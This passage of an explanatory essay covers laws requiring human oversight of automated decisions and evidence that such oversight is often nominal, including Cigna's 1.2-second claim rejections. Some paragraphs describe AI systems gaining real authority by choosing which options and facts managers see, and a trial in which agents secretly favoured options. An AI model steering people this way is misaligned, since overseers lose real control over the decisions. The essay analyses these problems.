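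Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid the ban just by having an employee click "approve". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and their involvement must be more than a token gesture. But as Huq points out, it is unclear whether meaningful review means deciding the case afresh or only checking that the procedure was correct.

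In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a company that did not make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score, and SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores while lenders made the decisions. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks nearly always refused a loan when the score was low.

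In effect, the Court looked for real authority, not just formal authority. It did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score, so a bank whose staff overrule the score in one case out of ten can't be sure whether its reliance counts as strong. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had made a similar distinction in 2016, when it held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community.

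Article 22 may soon become weaker. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, an amendment proposed by the European Commission would replace the ban with conditional permission. A company could claim that a contract made automation necessary even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, dropped this change. The Council agreed its position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, so the original Article 22 still applies in December 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

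Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not generally require a person to make or approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people at a distance, for example by face recognition, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

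These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's list of high-risk areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) explains that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline.

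The UK has moved in the direction the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, but they must tell people about each decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

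California has a narrower and firmer rule, SB 1120. Since January 2025, it has barred health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that judgement, and they must consider the patient's clinical history and circumstances.

| Rule | What it requires of a person | Status in December 2026 |
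|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Meaningful involvement in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Supervision, with the power to override or stop the AI | Starts in December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Intervention when the person affected asks for it | In force |
| California's SB 1120 | Making every decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary | In force |

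Of the four laws, only California's clearly reserves the decision to a person. Article 22 comes close when no exception applies, because a person must then have real influence on the outcome. The AI Act requires human supervision, but an organisation can supervise the AI and still let it decide nearly everything. The new UK rule mostly protects the right to be heard, and leaves organisations free to choose whether a person or the AI makes the first decision.

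California's law also lets an AI approve care without a clinician. This makes sense if a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful approval, and the insurer already has a financial reason to prevent wrongful approvals. But the clinician who refuses care may work for the insurer, so the law guarantees that the person has medical training but not that they share the patient's aims.

### Whether people can do what these rules assume

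Rules like these often assume that a person with the power to correct an AI will use that power well. Green (2021) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that the evidence contradicts this assumption. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, so they accept some bad advice and reject some good advice. The bail judges, recruiters and radiologists in earlier sections all made such mistakes.

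Green also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. An agency that would hesitate to let a controversial algorithm decide on its own may adopt it if an official makes the final decision. If the official can't catch the algorithm's mistakes, the oversight policy has encouraged the agency to use a faulty algorithm without correcting its faults. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can both blame the official.

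Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reaches a similar conclusion about Article 22. Adam-Prassl considers several purposes for the right, from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity, and finds that the right has achieved none of them. The paper proposes legal mechanisms that do more than put a human in the loop.

The evidence is less one-sided than these conclusions suggest, because some people can correct an AI in some settings. A tenth of the judges who overrode the bail algorithm did better than it, and blocking the better half of Zalando's price overrides reduced profit. But lawmakers who require human involvement everywhere can't assume that the overseers will have this ability.

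Poland's job centres are a rare case with data on how often officials used such a power. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get, and clerks could change the category. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, whereas the bail judges overrode their algorithm in 18 percent of cases. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, later attributed the clerks' low rate to a lack of time, fear of superiors and a belief that the software was objective. Poland has since abolished the system.

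At AI companies, agents can produce more work than anyone could read, so people may never see most of it. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's reports that its monitoring passed on between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its internal coding agents' records for further review. Those records mostly cover routine tasks, not decisions about people's rights.

### When the AI chooses the options

A person who studies every case carefully may still have little control if an AI selects what they see. Park argues that an AI can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs between them, even if managers keep the formal right to sign off. Firms use AI to sort incoming cases, suggest courses of action and summarise long documents because managers have too little time to do this themselves. For the same reason, managers are unlikely to look for an option the AI left out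 or a fact missing from its summary.

Suppose the hiring firm's AI picks three of the 400 applicants and the manager chooses one of them. If the AI's ranking is unrelated to what the manager is looking for, the best of the three will be, on average, about 100th in his own ranking of all 400. If the AI shows him 20 applicants, the best will be about 19th. The manager has the final say in both cases, but the length of the list greatly affects how good a choice he can make. In practice, he and the AI will agree about many qualities, so he would lose less than these figures suggest.

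The manager could ask the AI to reconsider, but rewording the question may not overcome the priorities that developers have trained into a model. By the measure Park uses, changing the recommendation of a model that favours an option 99 percent of the time takes a shift about three times as large as for a model that favours it 90 percent of the time. A manager who describes the problem in several ways and always gets the same answer may mistake the AI's rigidity for confirmation that the answer is right.

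Park's experiments measured how far AI models would change their recommendations, not whether managers lost control. The claim about real authority rests on economic theory, although it fits the trial mentioned in the previous section, in which people usually chose the option their AI agents had secretly favoured.

The rules leave a gap. A law can require a clinician to make the decision and review the patient's history, but a clinician who reads only an AI's summary of that history depends on what the AI included. The SCHUFA judgment comes closest to addressing this, because the court considered what determined the final decision. But a shortlist or summary doesn't give a court a single number to compare with the outcome.

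### How Cigna's doctors rejected claims

Many American states already expected a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Rucker, Miller and Armstrong of ProPublica and The Capitol Forum describe how this review worked at Cigna, one of the largest insurers.

Cigna's software checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that the company considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. When the two did not match, it passed the claim to a company doctor to reject. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Former employees said the doctors signed off these rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

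Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending even two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna's procedure therefore gave the doctors no time for the review they were supposed to do.

The doctors had formal authority over every claim, but in practice the software determined the outcome. It was a simple matching program, not a modern AI, so people can lose control of decisions even to simple technology. A better program would have made fewer mistakes but given the doctors no more reason to read the files.

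Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process sped up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures and took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. But patients could still have to pay the bill, and the company's explanation does not show that doctors really reviewed the claims.

The right to appeal did not offer much protection either. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal. In the earlier example, if people appealed 5 percent of the wrong decisions and 5 percent of the right ones, the reviewer would correct one or two wrong decisions and reverse about two right ones. The right to appeal improves decisions only if people with good grounds know they have them and think an appeal is worth the trouble.

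California's law should prevent a repeat of this, because a clinician can't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum time, and a patient who receives a signed letter can't tell how long the clinician spent, so someone with access to the insurer's records has to check.

An agency can also discourage disagreement by the way it organises the work. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for an AI to draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, which would cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review every draft and sign it if they agreed. A referee who disagreed would have to revise the draft, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

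If revising a ruling took the old three hours, one disagreement would take as long as signing 36 drafts. The referee would also know that only disagreements led to an investigation. Even a conscientious referee might then let a doubtful ruling pass, especially if managers expected everyone to meet the five-minute target. As with requiring reasons for overrides, the agency could reduce this pressure by also investigating a random sample of signed rulings.

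### Testing whether the person really decides

An organisation can check whether its overseers are doing anything, most simply by looking at records of how often they override the AI and how long they take to decide.

If audits have shown that an AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases, a reviewer who catches four fifths of these errors should override it at least eight times in 500 cases, on average. The chance that such a reviewer would override none of the 500 is about 1 in 3,000, so a record with no overrides is strong evidence that nobody is reviewing the cases properly. Eight overrides are much weaker evidence of proper review, because someone could have picked eight cases at random. Time records have the same limitation. They proved that Cigna's doctors were not reading the files, but someone can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

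The Polish and Cigna figures show that such records can reveal when people approve decisions without reviewing them. The case that measuring overrides improves review is weaker. In the earlier image-classification experiment, people followed the AI less and became less accurate when they expected someone to look at how often they followed it. If a regulator set a minimum override rate, staff would probably meet it by overriding whichever cases were easiest to change.

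Planting flawed proposals is a more direct test, because the organisation knows which ones the reviewer should reject. A fairly small number is enough. Suppose a good reviewer catches 80 percent of planted flaws and a poor one catches 40 percent. If passing requires catching at least 13 of 20, about 3 percent of good reviewers will fail and about 2 percent of poor ones will pass.

The best support for planting flaws comes from airport security, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage to test screeners and keep them alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in artificial images similar to these X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Planting flaws should therefore help people notice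 real ones by making flaws less rare. However, later work by the same group found that people who see more targets also report more that are not there, so planted flaws may also lead to more needless overrides.

Finding a gun in a picture of a bag is also much easier than finding a bad argument in a benefits ruling. Flaws planted to test reviewers would have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, including facts left out of a summary or a good option left off a list. A reviewer who catches wrong dates but misses omissions would pass an easy test and still leave the real authority with the AI.

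Organisations can also give reviewers what they need to disagree with the AI. Passi and Singh, who studied people overseeing AI agents in a biology laboratory, list four requirements: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a view of its actions, control over its behaviour, and the chance to intervene in time. Being able to pause an agent, for example, is of little use to someone who can't see what it has been doing. Their fieldwork clearly shows what goes wrong when one of these is missing, but they did not measure how much supplying them improves decisions.

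Experimental evidence supports having people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several designs for presenting an AI's advice to 199 people. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. They liked the most effective designs least, which may explain why few products work this way.

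The evidence that independent information improves people's decisions is stronger than the evidence that extra time alone does. The bail judges who beat the algorithm used facts it did not have, and radiologists diagnosed better when they could see the patient's history. Extra time makes little difference if people spend it looking at the AI's own summary. But people need time to read independent information, and Green notes in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

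Real review would remove some, but not necessarily all, of the savings that led the organisation to buy the AI. If Nevada's referees spent an hour with the hearing transcript and formed their own view before opening the AI's draft, each ruling would still take two hours less than it did before the AI. The agency would have to give up its five-minute target, and it would learn how often its referees disagree with the AI.

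Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision before using it, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If no form of oversight met these requirements, the agency could still decide without the algorithm. Where the law allows, it could also ask for approval to let the algorithm decide openly, with the agency answerable for the mistakes.
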